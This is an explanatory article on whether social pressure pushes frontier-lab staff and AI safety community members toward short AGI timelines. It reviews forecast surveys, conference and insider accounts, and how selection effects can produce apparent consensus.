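# Social pressure toward short AI timelines in frontier labs and AI safety communities

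## What AI timelines are and how expectations moved after 2022

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the work humans do. Governments, companies and charities plan around these forecasts, as do people deciding whether to start a long PhD. Before about 2022, a researcher who expected AGI within a decade or two risked looking unserious. Since then, some people in and around the companies that build the most capable models, and in groups worried about the dangers of those models, have described the opposite pressure. In their circles, expecting AGI late can make a person seem out of touch.

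### What a timeline contains

A full timeline gives a probability for each future year. The median forecast is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and people usually repeat only that year.

A median doesn't show how wide and lopsided these forecasts are. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as an example. It predicts when AI will match top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038,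 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Someone with a distribution like Ord's can truthfully say both that AI might transform the world within a few years and that it will probably take more than ten. Ord suspects that a substantial amount of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Social pressure could therefore change what other people hear without changing anyone's forecast, simply by changing which part of it people emphasize.

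AI timelines depend heavily on how AGI is defined. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences and randomly assigns them different versions of the question. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2047 but full automation an even chance only by 2116, even though an occupation is made up of tasks.

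Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. They note that respondents considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before answering about full automation, and that only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who quote 2047 may be citing the same survey as those who quote 2116.

Forecasts from 2026 are no easier to compare. The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, had polled its panel of experts and skilled forecasters using a demanding definition: AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median was 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI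 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean-language comparison of these forecasts, asks how anyone will score the State of AI Report's undefined prediction once 2027 is over. The 23-year gap between the two dates reflects some real disagreement about AI, and probably also some disagreement about what "AGI" means.

### The labs and the safety community

Reports of pressure come from frontier labs and the AI safety community, which overlap. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders, organisations and forums focused on catastrophic risk from AI. Many of its members joined through effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited money and time, or through LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

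People move between frontier labs and AI safety communities. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and later sat on OpenAI's board. Money has moved too. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds safety organisations, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Ideas spread even more easily. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, recorded Toner's *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025) for its students to listen to, so newcomers can learn a former OpenAI board member's view of timelines along with the basics of the field.

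### How expectations moved

Predicting that AGI would arrive soon used to put researchers at a professional disadvantage. A researcher who named an early date could expect to defend it at length. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 partly because some of their colleagues took the prospect of machine superintelligence seriously while others ignored it or "considered [it] science fiction".

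Even so, the experts who answered Müller and Bostrom gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. Later surveys produced later dates. AI Impacts obtained a median of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in the summer of 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that also arrived at 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then came out, and when AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, the median was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022.

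The researchers calculated the 2047 figure by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, averaging the curves, and finding where the average crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Question wording also had a large effect. The half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while the half who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 2022 figure of 37 years, which combined both question formats, so the method is unlikely to have created the shift.

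A change in who answered doesn't seem to explain the 13-year change either. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but in the study's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that respondents from the two original venues had very similar opinions to the full sample. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. That bias would have to have grown sharply within about a year to produce the change. AI Impacts did find one bias toward later dates. According to its *FAQ* on methods, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did, and they were less likely to respond.

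Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of the dates moved later. This is partly because most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier. But respondents in 2023 may also have been influenced by the general mood about AI, as well as reassessing what it could do.

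Any such mood extended beyond the AI safety community. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper bound on the share who belonged to the community. It is hard to attribute a 13-year shift among conference authors at large to the social norms of a few labs and safety groups. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so its published data end just as reports of social pressure become more common.

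Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions and earn a score for accuracy, fell further. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the site's forecast for a weak form of AGI had moved about 25 years earlier since early 2020, to January 2026. Convergence Analysis, a research group that collected timeline forecasts, recorded a drop from 2041 to 2031 for a fuller form of AGI in the year to February 2024.

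Forecasts have not moved in only one direction since then. In February 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2033, two years later than it had been in 2024. By the middle of 2026 it had moved earlier, to November 2030. The weak form of AGI did not arrive in January 2026, and by then the site's users had moved their forecast for it to September 2027. Social pressure that only pushed dates earlier would not easily produce such reversals, but anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so it may be a poor guide to what people say inside labs.

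Well-known individuals also shortened their timelines by 2023. According to Convergence Analysis, Yoshua Bengio went from "decades to centuries" to 5–20 years, and Geoffrey Hinton went from 20–50 years to "20 years away or less". In the safety community the change started earlier, before ChatGPT. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecasting report for Open Philanthropy, moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040 two years later. She wrote in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that very short timelines had become far more common over those two years on LessWrong and in parts of machine learning.

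As forecasts moved earlier, the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines also changed. Toner recalls that people with short timelines used to argue for a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of it in the next 30. By April 2025, when Toner's essay appeared, leaders of AI companies were speaking of one to five years, and many sceptics had settled on 10 or 20, a range once considered short. The two extremes Ord identifies fit this description. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, who is known for long timelines, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* counts a median of 2031 as short. By November 2026, Croxton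 (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

The convergence Toner describes holds best for the industry and the critics who argue with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with a median of 2050, falls outside the window of three to twenty years, as do the AI Impacts respondents. A forecast of 2040 would have looked bold in 2016 but may now look complacent in some offices, so researchers studying social pressure can't identify dissenters by their forecast dates alone.

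### Three claims and a rival explanation

Talk of pressure toward short timelines tends to run together three separate claims.

Social pressure may mean a norm in which people in labs and safety groups think better of a colleague who forecasts 2028 than of one who forecasts 2045, and everyone knows it. Such a norm could exist without any further effect if those who disagree simply put up with the mild disapproval.

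Social pressure toward short timelines may change what people say without changing their private forecasts. They might round their dates down, emphasize the earlier part of their forecast range, or keep quiet in meetings. If so, a confidential survey should produce later dates than a public panel discussion.

Or it may mean that the norm changes what people believe. This possibility would be the most serious for anyone who relies on the forecasts, because even the answers people gave in confidence would no longer be independent judgements. It is also the hardest to establish, since people who change their minds for social reasons can usually offer other reasons.

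People may not know what their colleagues expect. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Grace and colleagues reported that 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", although the forecasts varied enormously. Many of these researchers must have misjudged how typical they were, so a norm among them could rest on a mistaken idea of what the others think.

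A simpler alternative to all three claims is that people changed their timelines in response to new evidence. Convergence Analysis thought the fall in expert forecasts was "almost certainly" a response to rapid advances in AI, though it warned that forecasters may be copying one another. People who publish their reasoning can usually point to something specific. *Updating my AI timelines* gives several reasons for its writer's change of mind. The writer had offered bets against short timelines, and others had come to see him or her as "a long AI timelines guy". In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire human software staff from late 2029 to mid-2028. They cited new measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, which were growing faster than they had assumed.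 In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and moved their dates only slightly earlier.

The record of the past two years favours this explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. If progress was faster than nearly everyone expected, shorter timelines were the correct response, and social pressure isn't needed to explain why people adopted them.

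But new evidence explains why forecasts changed over time better than it explains why groups disagree at the same moment. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could read the same published results as the staff of any lab, and its median was still 2050. Different definitions account for part of the gap between the panel and lab staff. Lab staff also see models before the public does, which is a legitimate reason to expect faster progress, and most of their colleagues share that expectation. An outsider cannot tell from the dates alone how much each of these factors contributes.

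## What insiders and visitors report about the pressure

Forecast dates don't show why people in the same lab or group tend to agree, but insiders and visitors can describe what happened when someone disagreed. Some report only that most people in the room expect AGI soon, which each person might have concluded independently. Others offer stronger evidence of pressure, saying that colleagues expect agreement and treat a later forecast as something its holder must keep defending or give up. The strongest evidence would be a penalty for forecasting a later date, such as a lost job, a refused grant or public ridicule.

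Most of the published testimony shows only that belief in short timelines is common. A few accounts describe an expectation to agree, and ridicule is the only documented penalty for disagreeing.

### Spring 2022, before ChatGPT

In early April 2022, a LessWrong user called on the leaders of effective altruism to warn their movement that dangerous AI might be only a few years away. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) followed a week in which Google announced the large language model PaLM and OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2. The author saw more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and wanted the whole movement to switch to advocacy among AI experts. The economics blog Marginal Revolution soon brought the appeal to readers outside the movement in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*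 (2022).

Many readers objected. One put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 10%. Another, who knew several of the movement's leaders, feared that a campaign with no plan would waste its influence. The author had assured readers that nobody would lose credibility by raising the alarm too early, but one person replied, "Crying wolf is always a thing." On 9 April another user offered a public bet against people with short timelines, which received 199 points. The next day the author withdrew the call, described the post as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised, but stood by the probabilities.

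The author wanted a whole community to change its position together, which comes close to an expectation to agree. But the person with short timelines was the one who apologised. Much of the criticism concerned the proposed campaign rather than the dates, so the episode isn't clear evidence of a stigma against short timelines either. It does suggest that in April 2022 members of the safety community could still argue openly for later dates and win approval for it. Opinion has since shifted, and three years later a commenter on the retracted "fire alarm" post wrote that it "was right, and the pushback was wrong". The same commenter misremembered ChatGPT as coming out a month after the retraction, when the gap was nearly eight months.

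In the same argument, a forum user predicted that a new survey of AI researchers would give a median date for human-level AI well before the old figure of about 2060, and many readers upvoted the comment. When AI Impacts published its 2022 survey a few months later, the median had barely moved since 2016. One person who had upvoted the prediction later said it had turned out mostly wrong. People on the forum had watched those around them shorten their timelines, and some apparently assumed that researchers everywhere were doing the same.

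Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote more directly about being expected to agree. In what he called an unfair rant, he addressed everyone who had told him, or expected him, to shorten his timelines after some new AI result. He probably wrote it in May 2022, since replies to it discuss Gato, a DeepMind model released that month.

Shah's objection rests on conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability under which a person's forecast today must equal the average of their possible forecasts tomorrow, weighted by likelihood. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by a certain year and is 80% sure that an impressive new model will appear in the next few months. If the model's appearance would raise the forecast to 32.5%, its failure to appear would have to lower the forecast to 20%, because 0.8 × 32.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 30%. Someone who already expected rapid progress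 should therefore change their forecast very little when that progress arrives. Shah's critics couldn't know how far his forecast should move, or even in which direction, without asking what he had expected.

Shah then suggested a kinder explanation, that people noticed his fairly short timelines were longer than their own and wanted to know why. He thought the easiest question for them to ask was why the latest result hadn't changed his mind. He named only two things that had changed it substantially: OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a complex video game with simpler methods than he had thought possible, and Cotra's forecasting report. He didn't report losing anything by disagreeing. His account is still good evidence of an expectation to agree, because he was the one being questioned and his timelines weren't even long.

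Both episodes happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so dating the pressure to "after 2022" is slightly misleading. By the spring of that year, some people in the safety community were already pressing others to shorten their timelines, in response to research results that most of the public never heard about. ChatGPT may have changed how many people joined in and how much resistance they met.

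Some people say their peers influenced their timelines. *Updating my AI timelines* describes almost everyone else moving towards earlier dates, except those who already expected transformative AI within 5 to 15 years and a few holdouts such as the economist Robin Hanson. The writer allowed for a "bandwagon effect", decided that a substantial change was justified anyway, and settled on a median of about 2047. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Abram Demski, another safety researcher, admits that his views have depended heavily on whom he talked to last. Neither writer describes any disapproval, so their accounts are evidence of influence but not of enforcement.

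### A charge of intolerance

University researchers could dismiss AI company leaders' claims of imminent AGI without much risk. Barfield's March 2025 article, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, reported that many researchers regarded such claims as marketing spin. The sharpest complaint about pressure came from a participant in effective altruism's own online forum.

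In April 2025 that person posted a prediction that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. Most of the reasons concerned AI itself, such as low scores on puzzles that people find easy and the lack of a visible effect on productivity. Another concerned the forecasters, whom the author called insular and "intolerant of disagreement" and compared to a subculture whose members recite ever smaller numbers to one another, from ten years to five, then three, then two.

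This alleges an actual penalty, but the author didn't describe anyone who had lost work, money or an invitation. The main example was the ridicule of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for arguing that current kinds of language models will never reach AGI. Some of this appeared in the replies, where one commenter called LeCun's arguments very weak and the author objected to people answering LeCun with a mocking video. The same commenter called the author's presentation of test scores "disingenuous". The author found this needlessly hostile, and the commenter said the same of the accusation of intolerance. Other readers expressed ordinary disagreement by asking for better measures of progress or offering bets.

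The most informative reply came from a safety researcher who also doubts that today's kind of model will scale to AGI. At an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area a couple of months earlier, this researcher had discussed the question with about two dozen people who work on AI safety. Nearly all of them wanted to hear the reasons. A few agreed, and most of the others had substantial counterarguments ready. But several newcomers seemed never to have considered that these models might fall short, or that the field of AI includes anything else.

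The researcher and the post's author drew different conclusions from these conversations. The post's author considers a community insular by definition if its newcomers have never encountered the opposing view. The researcher had found curiosity where the post described intolerance. They can both be right, because a group can treat dissenters well and still have so few that new members never meet one. A lone dissenter in such a group carries a real burden, though a much milder one than the post alleges, because they have to explain their position to everyone while people who share the common view are rarely asked to explain theirs.

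The same researcher noticed that people who were asked for numbers usually left 10% or 20% for the possibility that AGI will need a completely different approach, but mostly forgot about that possibility in conversation. The researcher admitted doing the same. A visitor who only listened to them talk would think they were more certain than they were.

### Three accounts of one conference

In October 2025, about 350 people from AI labs, safety organisations, government and the press met in Berkeley for a conference called The Curve. At least three of them published their impressions, so readers can check the accounts against each other.

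Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly released language models, gave the most quoted description. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, he remarked that nobody at The Curve was discussing how the models work and that "everyone here is totally convinced that AGI is coming soon". He also noticed that many debates started from the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, in which AI automates first the engineers who run experiments and then AI research as a whole. Lambert worried that people were treating the sequence as certain and arguing only about the dates. This framing lets people disagree over 2028 or 2035, but someone who doubts the sequence has to dispute the premise first.

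Lambert does doubt it. He expects AI to automate the work of research engineers in three to seven years, but not the full job of an AI researcher within the next five to ten. He called this position "daunting" to hold and explain, though the reasons he gave are mostly intellectual rather than social. His view depends on messy first-hand knowledge of how science works, and he had to defend it just as AI systems were starting to write papers that good academic venues accept. He also thought complicated positions like his make poor rhetorical devices, which would put them at a disadvantage in any debate against a simple story of acceleration.

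Nobody seems to have treated Lambert badly for it. He gave a talk at the conference, and over dinner he discussed his arguments with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt summarised Lambert's position back to him, and they found they agreed about much of the automation to come but expected it on slightly different timelines. Interconnects is therefore good evidence that the view is common, but weak evidence of social pressure to hold it.

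Not everyone shared the common view. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Eli Pariser found broad agreement that progress would keep accelerating but "lots of debate about how quickly". He reported a general sense that self-improving AI was still some time away, "possibly just a few years, possibly much longer". Pariser runs a nonprofit that works on online communities and has no obvious stake in the question. He described one session in which *AI 2027*'s lead author worked out points of agreement with Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI will spread through society slowly, like earlier technologies. In another, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris debated whether intelligence alone would let an AI take over the world.

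Lee wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that "a lot of people" at the conference were "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. He thought people who consider AI practically useless were "not as well represented", although he shared a panel with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the technology. Lee doesn't think human-level intelligence is very close.

All three men left with reservations about the majority view. Two of them had spoken from the stage, which suggests the organisers weren't trying to punish late forecasts. But a conference that invites sceptics to hear them argue may differ from an ordinary workplace, where the same disagreement would come up every day and might affect who gets to lead a project.

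### House parties and hallways

Andrej Karpathy described the wider San Francisco scene the same month. He had co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving team, but had left both companies by then. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, and afterwards described his timelines as "5-10X pessimistic" compared with what people would hear at a San Francisco AI house party or read on Twitter. Dan Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, quoted the remark approvingly as a middle position between doom and scepticism.

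Taken literally, Karpathy's multiplier means that partygoers expected AGI in one or two years. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, restated the comparison as one with "many public predictions", which changes its meaning. Elon Musk's prediction in that article (that year or the next) fits the multiplier. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was predicting AI smarter than any human in any specialty by 2030, and Karpathy's ten years is only about twice as long. If Karpathy was right about the parties, guests were naming earlier dates than Altman was naming in public, which would be hard to explain as repetition of company marketing. Guests may have been trying to outdo each other, they may have known something about unreleased models, or Karpathy may have been exaggerating for effect.

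Karpathy suffered no visible harm for disagreeing. Roytburg reported that one technology executive thought the interview might burst the AI bubble, and that a podcast host said the industry was suffering "whiplash". Lee found himself agreeing with Karpathy. Someone with Karpathy's reputation can call ten years "a very bullish timeline for AGI" and make news. A junior engineer who said the same thing at one of those parties might get a different reception, but we can't tell from Karpathy's remark.

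The house parties may be unusual even within AI. In late 2024, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, and his friends wondered how much of a bubble they lived in. Gao bet that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, wouldn't know what AGI was. He recounts in *My hobby* that he asked 38 attendees there what the letters stood for, and 63% could say. The sample was small and informal, and some people may have known the idea without the abbreviation. Still, if a third of attendees can't expand "AGI", they are unlikely to judge each other by when they expect it.

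Reporters at NeurIPS in San Diego a year later came away with different impressions. Hemmadi (2025), in *Nobody is talking about a bubble at the world’s biggest AI research conference*, found that the hallway conversations among more than 20,000 researchers were about how AI systems work and how to improve them, a subject Lambert had found missing at The Curve two months before. Alex Reisner, writing for *The Atlantic*, met many people there who spoke about AI in grand terms. Frank Landymore, summarising Reisner's report for Futurism, thought visions of doom were clearly on many attendees' minds. A reporter can find both kinds of conversation in a crowd that size. Neither report includes a researcher who felt obliged to name an early date.

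Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the common view its best-known name, the "San Francisco Consensus". He explained it in a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in March. By his account, people there believe that AI will soon start to improve itself. They think a company with a thousand excellent researchers could then add perhaps a million AI researchers, limited mainly by electricity, and reach superintelligence within two to three years. Schmidt attributed this belief to everyone in San Francisco, then corrected himself to "everyone I know, anyway".

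That correction matters because a former Google chief's acquaintances are not a representative sample of the city. Schmidt also partly distanced himself from the consensus he described. He told the audience that self-improving AI was "not happening yet" and that the science for fully human-like agents did not exist. He attributed the belief to programmers' shock at watching AI do work they had spent their lives learning to do, which he had felt as a former programmer himself, and not to conformity. The Singju Post therefore documents a common view, but also a reason people might have reached it separately.

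### Contempt for late forecasts

The clearest example of ridicule comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. By his own account, when someone asked whether people deserved credit for having published timelines shorter than 30 years in 2025, he replied that this only showed more intelligence than a potted plant. The reply implied that anyone whose timeline was still longer than 30 years hadn't shown even that much intelligence. Another user remembered the remark as an insult to everyone in effective altruism who changed their mind only after ChatGPT, and Yudkowsky angrily corrected that account.

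One famously blunt writer's insult is not a community norm, but he is among the most influential people in the community, and he was publicly judging people by their timelines. The insult would not have applied to a forecast of 2045, so it puts no pressure on anyone to say 2028 instead.

Yudkowsky remembers earlier pressure toward long timelines. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he said he believed that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had relied on badly reasoned, overly long timelines. He argued that these beliefs controlled funding and that their holders promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main example was Cotra's 2020 report, and he recalls that leaders who disagreed with it mostly expected AGI even later. This is the memory of one participant who was on the losing side, and he was asking readers to correct it before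 he wrote a longer critique. But if it is even partly accurate, some of today's contempt for late forecasts comes from people who felt ignored when they predicted earlier dates.

### The missing witnesses

Very few people who work at frontier labs have published first-hand accounts of what happens there to a colleague with a late forecast. Those with lab experience who have spoken publicly tend to describe something else. Shah was at DeepMind when he complained about pressure, but he didn't say it came from colleagues. Gao described a bubble that he and his friends could joke about and measure, and Karpathy was talking about parties.

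Pariser came closest to describing the inside of the labs, but he relied on what attendees told him. One person said the general belief there was that nothing stands between current methods and human-level AI, and that existing techniques will keep improving, new ones will keep arriving, and computing power will keep up. Pariser considered this "a bit maximalist". He also met people from the big labs who thought the future too chaotic to predict, so the belief isn't unanimous even among staff who attend conferences about it. His account doesn't show whether a manager would hold a forecast of 2045 against an employee.

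The lack of published reports of penalties is hard to interpret. Penalties may be rare, but an employee passed over for having late timelines would also have good reasons not to publish the story while still working in the industry, and might never learn why it happened. The people who do speak publicly can disagree with little risk to their careers: a former chief executive, a co-founder of OpenAI, and writers with their own newsletters and audiences. The published record includes no one like a new hire whose next project depends on a manager's good opinion, who would be a better witness.

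## How selection produces agreement without anyone changing their mind

The people Lambert met at The Curve may have believed long before they arrived that AGI was coming soon. A selection effect is a skew in a group's views caused by who joins, who stays or who answers a question, without anyone changing their mind. It can make a group seem to enforce agreement even when nobody has pressured anyone.

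### How small filters add up

Suppose 1,000 researchers could work on AI safety, and they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Those who expect it soon have a stronger reason to join the field, because the problem looks more urgent to them. The joining rates below are invented.

| Expects AGI | Researchers | Share who join | Members of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 200 | 10% | 20 |
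| In 10 to 25 years | 300 | 3% | 9 |
| Later | 500 | 1% | 5 |

Only 20% of the researchers expect AGI within 10 years, but they make up 20 of the field's 34 members, or 59%. A visitor would see that most members hold short timelines and could easily assume they had persuaded each other.

Further filters multiply the effect. Suppose members with short timelines are twice as likely as their colleagues to be invited to a private meeting. The ratio of short timelines to longer ones rises from 20:14 to 40:14, so members with short timelines make up 74% of the guests. If they are also 1.5 times as likely as the other guests to answer a survey there, the ratio becomes 60:14, and they supply 81% of the answers. Someone who saw only the survey would see about 80% agreement on a view that one-fifth of the original researchers hold.

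### Who joins, who leaves and who speaks

A similar selection effect may have affected forecasts for decades. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. In an older collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other specialities. People outside the field gave even later dates, though the collection included few of them.

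AGI researchers might also have known something that others didn't. AI Impacts could not rule that out, and treated the two-decade gap as a rough upper limit on the bias. It is similarly hard to tell how much the forecasts of lab staff today reflect early access to models, and how much they reflect the expectations that led them to take the job.

Departures can shift a group's views in either direction. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may leave because they are tired of colleagues who plan for 2030, but someone who expects it in 2030 may also leave out of alarm. Kokotajlo, for example, had short timelines when he left OpenAI.

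Some of those who stay speak more often than others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others will describe a world without it and may not think of that as a prediction. Anyone who collects forecasts from the books will therefore find only early ones. Conference talks and podcasts probably work in a similar way, since "AI will transform your job in three years" is usually a better topic than "it won't".

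Surveys can add another filter, because people choose whether to reply. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports estimates from people working on long-term AI issues, and a reader who kept a database of such estimates found them notably higher than several others. One possible reason is that more worried people were more likely to reply.

### The Summit on Existential Security

A survey from February 2026 shows what a heavily selected group believes. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Before the event, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would exist. They defined AGI as AI that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy", doing each job better and more cheaply than a person. The definition requires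 only that this automation be feasible, not that employers adopt it.

The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Only 22% put the 50% point at 2030 or earlier, and 73% put it at 2035 or earlier. Several respondents said their dates would have been earlier if physical jobs were excluded, one of them by one to three years.

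The leaders' answers vary more than talk of a uniform belief suggests. Nearly four in five put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 below 50%, and the guests at Karpathy's house parties would have considered most of the leaders' timelines long. Each answer is also a median, so it doesn't show how uncertain that person was.

The leaders' forecasts were close together, though, compared with those of AI researchers in general. One reader interpreted the published charts from AI Impacts' 2023 survey as showing that the middle half of conference authors' forecasts for full automation ranged from about 2045 to after 2120. Much of that range comes from the question about occupations, but the middle half of the Summit forecasts still spans only five years.

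A critic who commented on the results called the process an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by some of the most central people in that circle, polled them, then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

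One of the organisers replied that an event about existential risk naturally selects for people who worry about it. But the organiser thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos, and said the organisers soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes instead of choosing which to promote. The organiser also had the impression that the field's leaders hold a wide range of views.

Only the part of this complaint about invitations concerns selection, because invitations determine who attends. Memos could instead change what attendees think. The critic's main example was a memo campaign about which risks deserve more money, so it probably had less effect on timeline forecasts.

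One reader listed groups that the invitations might have neglected, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers and people close to Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of the groups listed were decently represented. Inviting more academics might have made the median much later, but inviting more campaigners probably would not have, since few people campaign to pause a technology they expect to be decades away. Another reader observed that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

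In the invented example, two moderate filters raised the share of people with short timelines from 20% to 74%, close to the 73% of Summit respondents who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2035. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests selection could produce a result like the Summit's without an extreme filter or anyone at the meeting feeling pressured.

### A panel with fewer believers

For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP): 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who earned the title through accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

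*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the first forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI lab heads. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions where the two could be compared. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they usually expected less progress.

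The panel's organisers also tested whether an expert's profession predicted their forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. If people working in the AI industry had much shorter timelines, industry experts should have stood out from economists, and they didn't. But only 20 of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group's forecasts could easily hide a strong skew inside the frontier labs.

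The panel's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On the same assumption, the experts saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047.

These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. With only an 80% chance that it arrives at all, the experts' overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That happens in the late 2050s, about halfway between 2050 and 2065, rather than in 2050.

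The latest of the 59 published answers from the Summit was 2045, which is still earlier than the LEAP experts' median. Different definitions explain some of the gap, though it's hard to say how much. LEAP's definition left out physical work, which should make its dates earlier, but set a higher standard of performance, which should make them later.

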